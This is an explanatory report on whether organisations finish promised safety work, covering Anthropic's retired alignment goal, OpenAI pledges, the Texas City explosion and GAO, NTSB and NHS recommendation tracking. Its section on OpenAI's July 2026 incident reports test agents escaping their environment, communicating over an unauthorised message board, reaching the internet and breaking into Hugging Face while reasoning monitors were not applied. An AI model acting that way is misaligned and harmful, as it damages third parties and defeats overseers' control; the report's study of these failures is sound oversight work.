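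In July, almost three months before its alignment goal fell due, Anthropic made a change to the goal that it described as a clarification but that probably gave it more time. The goal included keeping the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, in line with the version used in training. Anthropic originally had to publish within 90 days of a relevant internal update. It now has 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If the company revised the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, the deadline for publishing would move from 30 May to 29 September. There is a good argument for the change, since a draft that never shapes a deployed model may not matter to anyone outside the company. But readers will notice that the deadline is looser only if they compare the two wordings.

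Anthropic's decision in October to retire the whole alignment goal is harder to classify, because the company had done much of the work. It had kept the Constitution public, tested models against it and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It had started checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

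Dropping the data checks is the better-supported decision. Anthropic tried the checks on one sample, then on another, and reported that they flagged nothing either time. But the log doesn't give the size of either sample, and a small one could easily miss a rare but serious problem. Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall in testing on misaligned models. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability, which appear to include this testing.

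Anthropic retired the goal after its deadline rather than lowering it beforehand. "Partly met, then withdrawn" would be a more accurate label than "retired", and the completion rate should count the goal as unfinished. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal, and Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

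## Case reports of known safety work left undone

Anthropic's public log recorded when the company retired a goal. Few organisations publish anything like it, so people usually learn about unfinished safety work after a resignation, a complaint or an accident. Three cases at OpenAI and one at an oil refinery emerged this way.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The research involved experiments on large models, so the team could do little without computing power.

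Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and were answerable for its research. But the announcement named nobody responsible for delivering the computing power, gave no yearly schedule, and did not explain how to measure the 20%.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips and that nobody had told the team what the promise meant in practice. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

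If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team should have received about 17 units within ten months on the first reading and about 4 on the second. On the third, receiving just one unit could have been on schedule. The company could therefore deny being late even if the team felt badly short of chips.

The shortage became public when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may not describe it fairly. But Leike complained about computing power under his own name, and OpenAI did not publish figures that would have settled the matter.

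Five US senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This could be much more computing power than the original pledge, because it isn't tied to what OpenAI had in 2023. But the purpose is also much broader, and might include work on a chatbot's content filters.

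The original four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading the pledge still isn't overdue. It has probably also become much easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later (20% ÷ 27 ≈ 0.7%). OpenAI could then meet the literal terms fairly easily, but the researchers would have gone without the chips when they needed them. A yearly target in chip-hours would have exposed the shortfall within the first year.

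### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI made a more detailed promise in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California's SB 53 required it to write and follow. The framework sorts models into three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, which covers models that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down. It lists harmful manipulation as a fourth category but defines no tiers for it.

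OpenAI OpCo LLC, a company rather than a person, is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI has committed to publishing "details of these assessments" when it launches each model, in the model's system card (a report on its abilities and safety) or elsewhere.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on the Seoul deadline, compared the releases with the framework and alleged at least three breaches of the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It didn't need leaked documents because both the promise and the system cards were public.

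OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

The wording leaves OpenAI some discretion, because the framework says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and does not expressly promise to publish the tier a model reaches. But it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A reader could reasonably expect "details" of an assessment to include its result, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework.

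The complaint is strongest on loss of control. For cyberattacks, readers could guess the tier in the new framework because OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older one. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. It does cover AI that improves itself, which the new framework treats as one route to losing control, but it doesn't cover other routes, such as a model deceiving its developer.

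OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February, when the Midas Project complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said that extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). After that dispute, OpenAI could easily have added a sentence to the May framework saying whether the tiers would be public.

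The September complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over its security incident in July. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. No court has therefore decided whether a company breaks the law by publishing test results without the tiers its own framework describes.

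### Warnings before OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models acted outside a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had told top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story carried by DT Next. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would be ready on time, and no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

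Employees told the newspaper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. But the reports don't identify anyone who had to answer the warning by a set date, and the only deadline in the reported exchange was for releasing the models.

OpenAI's systems and staff also detected signs of trouble while the tests were running. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report.

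| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and others reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board | Decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage | Fixed the faults it had found; tests resumed |
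| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed that someone had broken in |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Set off the investigation that identified OpenAI's own models |

OpenAI attributes the lack of an earlier response mainly to a failure to pass on information. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why agents were communicating through it. Yet one team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. The people who knew about the problem did not act because they either lacked the authority or did not think it serious enough.

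The company's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase that Metz and Stone also quote, while its blog post says that they "should have". Only "could" leaves open whether the staff made a reasonable decision with what they knew.

OpenAI also already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, which might have helped. It used this software on much of its other work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the employees' reported complaint that monitoring of the tests was inadequate, though less strongly than it seems to, because OpenAI is judging a later version of the monitor in hindsight.

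OpenAI did not immediately suspect its own models when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data (Fortune, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the most useful of the changes for follow-through, because it sets a time limit and makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June someone had to decide to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has not said whether the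 June alert would have counted as severe under the new rule.

OpenAI already had written rules, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them. The governance framework it published in May described an incident response plan with procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams. OpenAI now says it is strengthening both the plan and how staff carry it out, but it has not published the plan or named the people who can stop a run. In September it disclosed another failure, in which new safeguards did not keep its latest model off the internet. This time it responded by pausing training of its most advanced models and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to DT Next.

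California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

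According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count them differently. The state is also seeking court orders, which could matter far more to OpenAI because they might restrict how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

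### Texas City and the duty to set dates

Long before these AI cases, US law required companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to set deadlines for their safety work. A 1992 federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, makes them carry out hazard reviews. Under paragraph (e)(5), the employer must have a system for addressing the findings promptly, document what it will do, finish as soon as possible, tell the workers affected, and "develop a written schedule of when these actions are to be completed".

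The rule sets no maximum time, so each employer chooses its own dates. It does not require a named person for each action, a public record or an outside check that the work is finished. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, lets employers reject a recommendation if they document good reasons.

BP's refinery in Texas City was subject to this rule on 23 March 2005, when workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The CSB found that BP had started the unit although staff had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure control valve. Everyone killed was in or near contractors' trailers close to the unit. BP had listed action items when it reviewed the plan to put a trailer there, and these were still open when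 the contractors moved in.

By the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33% of the action items from its incident investigations, and the unit that exploded had closed 31%, according to the CSB. These percentages don't show how well the scheduling rule worked, partly because they don't separate overdue items from those not yet due. An item opened in December and due in March would count as open without being late. Incident investigations also fall under a different paragraph of the regulation, which requires employers to resolve findings promptly and document the result but doesn't mention a written schedule.

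At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel's 2007 report found that BP had sometimes not dealt promptly with problems found in hazard assessments, audits, inspections and investigations, or tracked them to completion. Auditors kept finding the same faults, especially overdue equipment inspections and tests. BP was already legally required to set dates for resolving problems found in hazard assessments, but this had not been enough.

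Weak enforcement is one likely reason the work was left undone. The CSB found that OSHA had carried out few comprehensive planned inspections under the regulation in the ten years before the explosion, and none at a refinery. BP, as the employer, had the duty to comply. The CSB traced the failures up to its board, which it said had not effectively overseen the prevention of major accidents. Managers and auditors already knew about many of the problems, but the public learned of them only after the fatal explosion.

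BP did not finish all the work even after the explosion. In September 2005 it agreed to pay OSHA about $21 million and correct the hazards. Four years later OSHA issued 270 notices alleging that BP had failed to correct hazards as agreed. BP contested them but paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle that part of the dispute. A binding agreement, heavy public attention and follow-up inspections did not get all the work done on time, although the inspections revealed what was missing and made the failure expensive for BP.

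### Learning from cases chosen after a failure

In all four cases, the organisation had identified the risk and either had a remedy or had promised one. In one case, outsiders could find the missing risk tiers by comparing public documents. In the other three, no public record showed the work falling behind before resignations or an accident revealed it.

| Case | Who was answerable | Date | Evidence that would have settled completion |
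|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Nobody named for delivery | End of four years | A yearly amount of computing power |
| Risk tiers | A company | Each model's launch | A published tier for each category |
| Security incident | Senior executives, with unclear rules on stopping a run | None reported for answering the warnings | Monitoring in operation on every test |
| Texas City | The employer | Dates chosen by BP for hazard findings | An inspection of the finished work |

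The causes of these failures differ more than they first appear to. Vague wording explains the dispute over risk tiers well, but not Texas City, where the level indicator was plainly broken. Texas City also had audits and closure figures, and managers already knew of the backlog, so better tracking alone would probably have given them just another report about it. In the OpenAI incident, existing information didn't reach the right people, and clearer authority to stop a test might have helped most. The reported pressure to release models on time fits the competition explanation, while the computing pledge looks more like an empty promise, though OpenAI may have meant it at the time.

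These cases cannot show how often unfinished safety work leads to harm, because people chose to study them after something had gone wrong. Suppose investigators examine seven refinery explosions and find a long list of unfinished safety tasks at six of the sites. How strongly this suggests that backlogs are dangerous depends on how common they are at refineries that did not explode, which the investigations don't show.

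| 700 hypothetical refineries | Explosions at sites with a backlog | Explosions at sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| Backlogs are rare | 6 of 100 (6%) | 1 of 600 (0.17%) |
| Backlogs are common | 6 of 600 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

The seven accident reports would be identical in both rows, even though a site with a backlog is 36 times as likely to explode as a site without one in the first row and equally likely in the second.

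Hindsight creates a similar problem within a single case. After an accident, investigators can search a long list of open items for the one that would have prevented it, and that item then looks more urgent than it did at the time. The decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's evaluation continue looks bad now, but judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts staff had received and how many had turned out to be harmless. The same figures would show how often the 30-minute rule is likely to interrupt work unnecessarily.

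The computing pledge and the missing tiers have a different selection problem. Nobody has linked either to an accident. They attracted attention because the company appeared to have broken its word. Promises that companies keep rarely make the news, so counting such stories would exaggerate how often companies fail to follow through. The count would also miss failures that nobody outside has noticed, which would make the rate look lower. News reports can't show which error is larger.

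Individual cases are better for disproving general claims than for estimating how common failures are. Texas City shows that a legal duty to write a schedule does not guarantee that the work gets done, and the OpenAI incident shows that a warning can reach several people in a company without stopping a test. Estimating how common such failures are requires a list of safety tasks drawn up before anyone knows the outcome, including the tasks that people finished without incident.

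## Registers that follow safety recommendations to closure

Two US government bodies track recommendations from the time they are made, including those that recipients carried out without incident. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Both publish the outcome of each recommendation and decide for themselves whether the recipient has done enough. Their records are therefore mainly evidence about public tracking and independent verification. They provide less evidence about named owners, because most recommendations go to an organisation rather than a person.

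### How GAO checks that an agency has acted

GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *Performance and Accountability Report*. Staff generally follow up with each agency at least once a year and post the status of open recommendations in a public database. In GAO's example of this process, an agency agrees to a recommendation in 2021, and staff later obtain documents showing that it changed a business practice in 2025.

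GAO sometimes finds that an agency has not assigned an owner. In 2022 it reported that the Navy had no comprehensive plans for predictive maintenance, which uses sensors and data to decide when equipment needs servicing, and had not identified the office responsible for introducing it. By fiscal 2025 the Navy had made the plans and identified the office. GAO counted this as an improvement, but it said only that the Navy was now better placed to decide how to adopt the technology, and no one had yet shown that ships were spending less time under repair.

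GAO also keeps a separate record of what its work has achieved, which few organisations that track recommendations do. To claim a benefit, staff must document that the agency substantially completed the action and that GAO's work led to it. For example, GAO recommended in 2021 that the Small Business Administration draw up an oversight plan for its pandemic loans. In 2025, GAO credited the resulting checks with saving $16.6 billion by stopping ineligible or fraudulent loans. GAO decides which benefits to claim, so it is partly assessing itself, but most of its dollar estimates come from outside sources.

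### Four years or five

GAO's main completion rate is the share of past recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed number of years. Its target is 80%.

| Fiscal year of the figure | Years allowed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 5 | 77% |

In 2025, the last row, GAO began allowing five years instead of four, so the higher rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The last two figures appear to describe the same recommendations, those made in 2020. Agencies had implemented 70% of them after four years and another 7% a year later. That gain is larger than the previous fifth-year average of 4 percentage points, but it doesn't show that agencies had become any faster. The four-year rate for recommendations made in 2021 would be a better test, but GAO's table does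 not include it.

GAO reasonably explained that it made the change because problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, and it labelled the new figure clearly. Still, readers who saw only the two percentages would get the wrong impression, much as they would from a company that leaves re-dated items out of its completion rate.

Any cut-off also counts slow work as undone. In 2016 GAO reported that student-loan borrowers, especially those in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching call centres, and recommended a minimum standard for opening hours. The Department of Education set one in October 2024. A 2014 recommendation to list tax breaks in the government's inventory of its programmes took until January 2025. A five-year cut-off would count both as failures, although both were complete after eleven years. The difference matters for safety recommendations because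 people remain exposed to the hazard until the work is done.

Rates also vary with the subject and the recipient. According to GAO, agencies have implemented about 84% of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of 2,148 items on duplicated or overlapping programmes by March 2026, and partially addressed another 5%. The combined 77% matches the five-year rate but includes unfinished work.

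The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a lower implementation rate. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* counts 139 recommendations from July 2011 to mid-September 2026. The office had implemented 76 (55%), 57 were still open, and GAO had closed the other six for reasons such as a programme ending. Counting every closed recommendation as implemented would raise the rate to 59% (82 of 139), and leaving out the open ones would raise it to 93% (76 of 82). Some of the open recommendations may be recent, so the 55% isn't directly comparable with GAO's five-year rate.

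### Letters to the person in charge

GAO marks some unimplemented recommendations as priorities, for instance because they could save large sums or end serious mismanagement. It lists them in letters to the heads of departments and agencies, and sent 31 in fiscal 2025. That year it also began writing to the chief financial officers and chief information officers of selected agencies. These letters are the closest GAO comes to naming an owner, since each lists the remaining work for a particular official.

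A letter doesn't always produce action. NASA, the US space agency, made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations, according to Legis1, including ones to make the costs of its Artemis programme more transparent and to manage cybersecurity risks. GAO chooses priorities from the recommendations that agencies haven't finished, which tend to be the harder ones. Comparing completion rates for priority and ordinary recommendations would therefore tend to understate any benefit from the letters.

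### What the NTSB means by "closed"

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It sends each one to the organisations best able to act, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline, and monitors it until closure, which usually takes several years. Some recipients have to reply. The federal pipeline regulator, for example, is legally required to respond to the board's recommendations, as PHMSA's *NTSB Safety Recommendations* explains, but it can still reject them.

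A new recommendation automatically gets the status "Open—Await Response". When a reply arrives, staff evaluate it and the board's members approve a new status. The main possibilities, as defined in NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are these:

| Status | What has happened | Is the safety problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans an action that would comply | Not yet |
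| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow | No |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient's response indicates that it has done what the board asked | Yes, as far as the response shows |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective another way | Yes, as far as the response shows |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused and further argument seems pointless, or it missed the time limits | No |
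| Closed, no response received | The recipient never replied | Nobody has shown that it is |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the recommendation was mistaken, or already complied | Depends on the reason |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events removed the need for the action | No action needed |
| Closed, superseded | A more suitable recommendation replaced it | Depends on the new one |

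Closing a recommendation that the recipient has refused is sensible, because the board can stop writing letters that won't change anyone's mind and the refusal stays on record. But the NTSB's labels prevent the kind of confusion that arose at Geismar only if people read the whole label, not just the word "closed".

Replacing old recommendations with a new one can make progress look better than it is. In its report on the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air plane near Buffalo, New York, the NTSB closed two recommendations from 2003 as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with a single one from 2010. The list became one item shorter although the recipient had not done what the board wanted. Measures of how long recommendations stay open would also count one new item instead of two that were seven years old. A register needs to link the old entry to the new one, as the NTSB's does here.

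Even when a recommendation is closed as acceptable, someone else may still have work to do. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, and part of the mechanism unscrewed in flight. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, and closed them on 15 April 2026. The company had rewritten its maintenance manual so that mechanics must replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. It had also told operators that it had not approved certain moisture seals, which could make the part harder to assemble correctly.

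De Havilland Canada had done what the board asked, so the closure is accurate for the manufacturer's task. But neither the closure nor the revised manual shows whether every Otter now has a lock ring and no unapproved seals. That depends on mechanics and operators, and someone would have to inspect the aircraft to find out.

In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. Most of the closed items probably date from earlier years, so a completion rate of 51% (67 ÷ 131) would be misleading. The board also counts a recommendation once when it issues it, however many organisations receive it, but once per recipient when it closes it. Of the 76 closures in those two groups, 88% were acceptable. That figure excludes recommendations that are still open, so it would be just as high if recipients did the easy items quickly and left the difficult ones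 for decades. A long-run rate would have to follow all the recommendations from a given year, as GAO's measure does.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the Geismar explosion, is stricter about dates than the NTSB. The CSB says its status for an acceptable plan requires "a written timetable for completion". The NTSB's equivalent requires only a planned action that would comply, although the NTSB can change the status to unacceptable if the recipient is too slow. With a timetable, anyone can see when the recipient is late.

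### A public tracker without an outside judge

GAO and the NTSB combine a public record with a judgement from someone other than the recipient. Agencies that judge themselves can rate risk lower than an outside reviewer would, as the Federal IT Dashboard shows. This public website lists major government computer projects with a risk rating from each agency's own chief information officer. GAO assessed 53 projects at 12 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit published in October 2026. GAO's ratings matched the agencies' for 27 projects, showed more risk for 24 and showed less for two.

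The split of 24 to 2 suggests that the agencies leaned towards optimism or that GAO's method is stricter than theirs, since careless errors should have gone in both directions about equally. Late updates partly explain the split, as agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time. Either way, publication alone did not keep the ratings accurate, and the same weakness could affect Anthropic's roadmap.

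The audit also found that the White House budget office had not yet carried out an earlier GAO recommendation to improve its oversight of troubled projects identified from the dashboard's ratings. In April 2026 the office announced that it would replace the dashboard, but did not say when.

### Too many recommendations in England

Hospitals and other healthcare providers in England receive safety recommendations from many more bodies, and usually nobody follows them to closure. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, and other national organisations examined the problem in meetings and workshops from March 2023. HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action* (2024) describes what they heard. Providers said they were "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations, some of them duplicate or contradictory, and did not know where to start.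 The paper cites earlier research that found more than 126 organisations had some regulatory influence over National Health Service (NHS) providers.

Most of the recommendations came without a cost estimate, so providers tended to favour those that fitted existing funding. Several participants thought that political attention helped too. One example was Martha's Rule, which came with financial support and helps patients and families get an urgent review if a patient's condition is worsening. Providers could easily pass over a cheaper recommendation that would prevent more harm if it had no budget or ministerial support.

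The body making a recommendation often doesn't know the burden of the work, which is c in the team model. Each new recommendation increases that burden because it competes for the same staff. Naming an owner would do little to help a ward manager who has 200 recommendations and time for only 20.

HSSIB acknowledges that costs are hard to estimate, and it does not carry out cost-benefit analyses of its recommendations. If a body identifies a danger but leaves the provider to choose a remedy, there is no specific remedy to price. A rough cost range for two or three likely remedies would still help the provider decide what to do first.

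Providers also felt unable to refuse recommendations. A hospital that rejects something labelled a safety improvement may look defensive to its staff and the public, even if the recommendation doesn't suit its patients. The NTSB's "reconsidered" status gives recipients a legitimate way to argue that a recommendation is wrong. Without such an option, a provider has a reason to leave the recommendation on a list without accepting or rejecting it.

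National inquiries, coroners (officials who investigate unexplained deaths) and HSSIB require recipients to respond, but most other bodies don't. Even where a response is compulsory, usually nobody tracks what happens next. HSSIB describes a family whose son died at 22 months. The coroner wrote to six national bodies about the dangers the case had revealed, and all six replied. The family found the replies generic and felt that the organisations were passing responsibility to one another, but they had no way to challenge a poor answer.

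The paper is based on discussions, so it doesn't measure what share of recommendations providers carried out. Providers also have an interest in saying they face too many demands. But the group included many of the national bodies that make those demands, and they called the situation "untenable". That makes the claim of overload credible, though nobody knows how much of the unfinished work it explains.

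Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has said that it produced hundreds of recommendations in the 1980s and 1990s, many of which told organisations fairly directly what to do. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, lets the recipient design the solution, and does not repeat a rejected recommendation without new evidence. This should produce fewer and more practical recommendations, but it also makes completion harder to judge, because a checker has to decide whether an unfamiliar solution achieves the outcome.

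England had some partial registers by 2024. NHS England, which then ran the health service nationally, had a searchable collection of 708 recommendations on maternity and newborn care. The body that manages national clinical audits had its own public collection. Such collections help people find duplicate recommendations, but they can track follow-through only if someone records what recipients did about each one.

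A pilot by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, came closer. Its tool listed 21 emergency medicine recommendations on one screen, where hospital staff could set priorities and track progress. Staff at the ten NHS trusts that tried it from October 2023 said it saved time and helped their boards oversee the work. HSSIB reports no completion rate for the pilot, so it is unclear whether the tool helped staff complete more recommendations.

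HSSIB's group planned to propose a wider register and a monitoring board that could refer unfinished recommendations to the health department. In the same month, September 2024, the public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London recommended a broader version, in which the government would keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary select committees, and of the steps taken in response. A family like the one HSSIB described could then see whether anything had followed the six replies.

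### Strong and weak actions

A register could follow every recommendation to completion and still have little effect on safety if the recommendations were weak. Safety specialists rank actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. For example, they could rank ways to stop a nurse from connecting a tube meant for a vein to a line that leads to the patient's spine.

| Strength | How it works | Example |
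|---|---|---|
| Strong | Redesign makes the error impossible or very difficult | Connectors that physically don't fit together |
| Intermediate | A prompt or an extra check makes people more likely to catch the error | A checklist at the bedside |
| Weak | People have to remember and take care | Training, a memo or a new written policy |

By this ranking, the locks at Geismar were a weaker action than the relief valves that the CSB preferred.

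Most recommendations in healthcare are for weak actions. In *Exploring the "Black Box" of recommendation generation*, Lea, Lawton and Vincent (2023) reviewed 11 studies of recommendations from local incident investigations. Fewer than 7% of the 4,579 recommendations were strong. The studies offered little explanation of how investigators arrived at their recommendations. One plausible reason weak actions are so common is that a hospital team can arrange training on its own authority within weeks, while a new connector needs money, a manufacturer and perhaps a national standard.

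An organization can therefore complete most of its recommendations and add little safety. Suppose 6 of a hospital's 100 recommendations are strong. Completing only the other 94 gives a completion rate of 94%, but it prevents fewer injuries than completing only the 6 strong ones if each strong one prevents more than about 16 times as many injuries as each of the others (94 ÷ 6).

Weak actions also tend to lose their effect after the register has closed them. If a hospital trains all its nurses and a fifth of them leave each year, only about half the nurses will have had the training three years later (0.8³ ≈ 51%), unless the hospital trains the replacements, yet the register will still list the action as complete. A connector that can't fit the wrong tube keeps preventing misconnections, although even a good design can fail if staff find a way around it.

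However, the ranking is a judgement about kinds of action and doesn't measure what a particular action achieved. Lea and colleagues found little evidence on whether the recommendations had improved safety. A register could record the strength of each action beside its status, and later the number of incidents of the kind it was meant to prevent. Readers could then check whether strong actions did more to prevent incidents than weak ones.

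### Power, staff and the choice of what to recommend

We can't tell from GAO's record how much of the work agencies would have done without it. GAO reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets. For example, after GAO questioned the Navy's plans to buy another frigate, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than it had requested, the price of one ship. An agency that ignores GAO may lose funding, a far greater loss than reputation alone. GAO also has more than 3,500 full-time staff. A watchdog nonprofit that published an identical register of AI companies' promises would have neither advantage, so there is little reason to expect it to get 77% of them carried out.

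Auditors can also affect the rate by choosing what to recommend. An auditor might make 100 easy recommendations, of which agencies implement 90%, and 100 difficult ones, of which they implement 50%. The overall rate is then 70% (140 ÷ 200). If the auditor drops half the difficult ones, the rate rises to 77% (115 ÷ 150), even though agencies implement 25 fewer recommendations, all of them difficult.

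GAO has some reason to be cautious in this way, because the implementation rate is one of its performance measures. But it also has targets for the money it saves and the number of other improvements it achieves, which reward ambitious recommendations. GAO reports making 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal 2026, 36% fewer than the year before, although it issued almost as many reports and other products. If the mix of easy and difficult recommendations also changed, the implementation rate for 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones.

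Comparisons with AI companies need even more care. By its own assessment, Anthropic completed 86% of the goals it had closed by December 2026, a higher rate than GAO's 77%. But Anthropic chose its goals, set the dates and judged the results, whereas GAO gives agencies recommendations they may not want and decides when they have finished. The periods also differ, because GAO allows five years and no AI company had a safety framework five years before December 2026.

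To test public tracking, researchers would ideally take similar recommendations made to similar organisations, publish the status of a random half, and keep the status of the rest private. The same inspectors would check both halves.

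## Controlled experiments on deadlines, plans, feedback and auditors

In experiments on students, patients, doctors and factories, researchers have decided at random who gets a deadline, a plan, feedback or a different kind of auditor. They do this because organisations that choose to adopt such measures tend to differ in other ways from those that don't.

Suppose ten careful companies finish 80% of their safety tasks and ten careless ones finish 40%, whether or not they set target dates. Eight of the careful companies set dates, but only two of the careless ones do. The companies with dates will finish 72% of their tasks on average and the others 48%, so dates will appear to raise the completion rate by 24 percentage points, though they have no effect. If a coin toss decided which companies set dates, the two groups would tend to have a similar mix of careful and careless companies, and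 both would finish about 60%.

Many of these researchers report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means the average person with the device does better than about 66% of those without it.

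### Deadlines

The best-known evidence for deadlines comes from studies that Ariely and Wertenbroch published in 2002. In one, 99 professionals on an executive course wrote three short papers, and those with evenly spaced, imposed deadlines reportedly got better grades than those who set their own. In another, 60 people each proofread three documents with 100 errors each, earning 10 cents per error found and losing $1 per day late. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly found 136.1 errors on average, while those with a single deadline after three weeks found 71.1. Deadlines people set themselves reportedly helped, but less than imposed ones.

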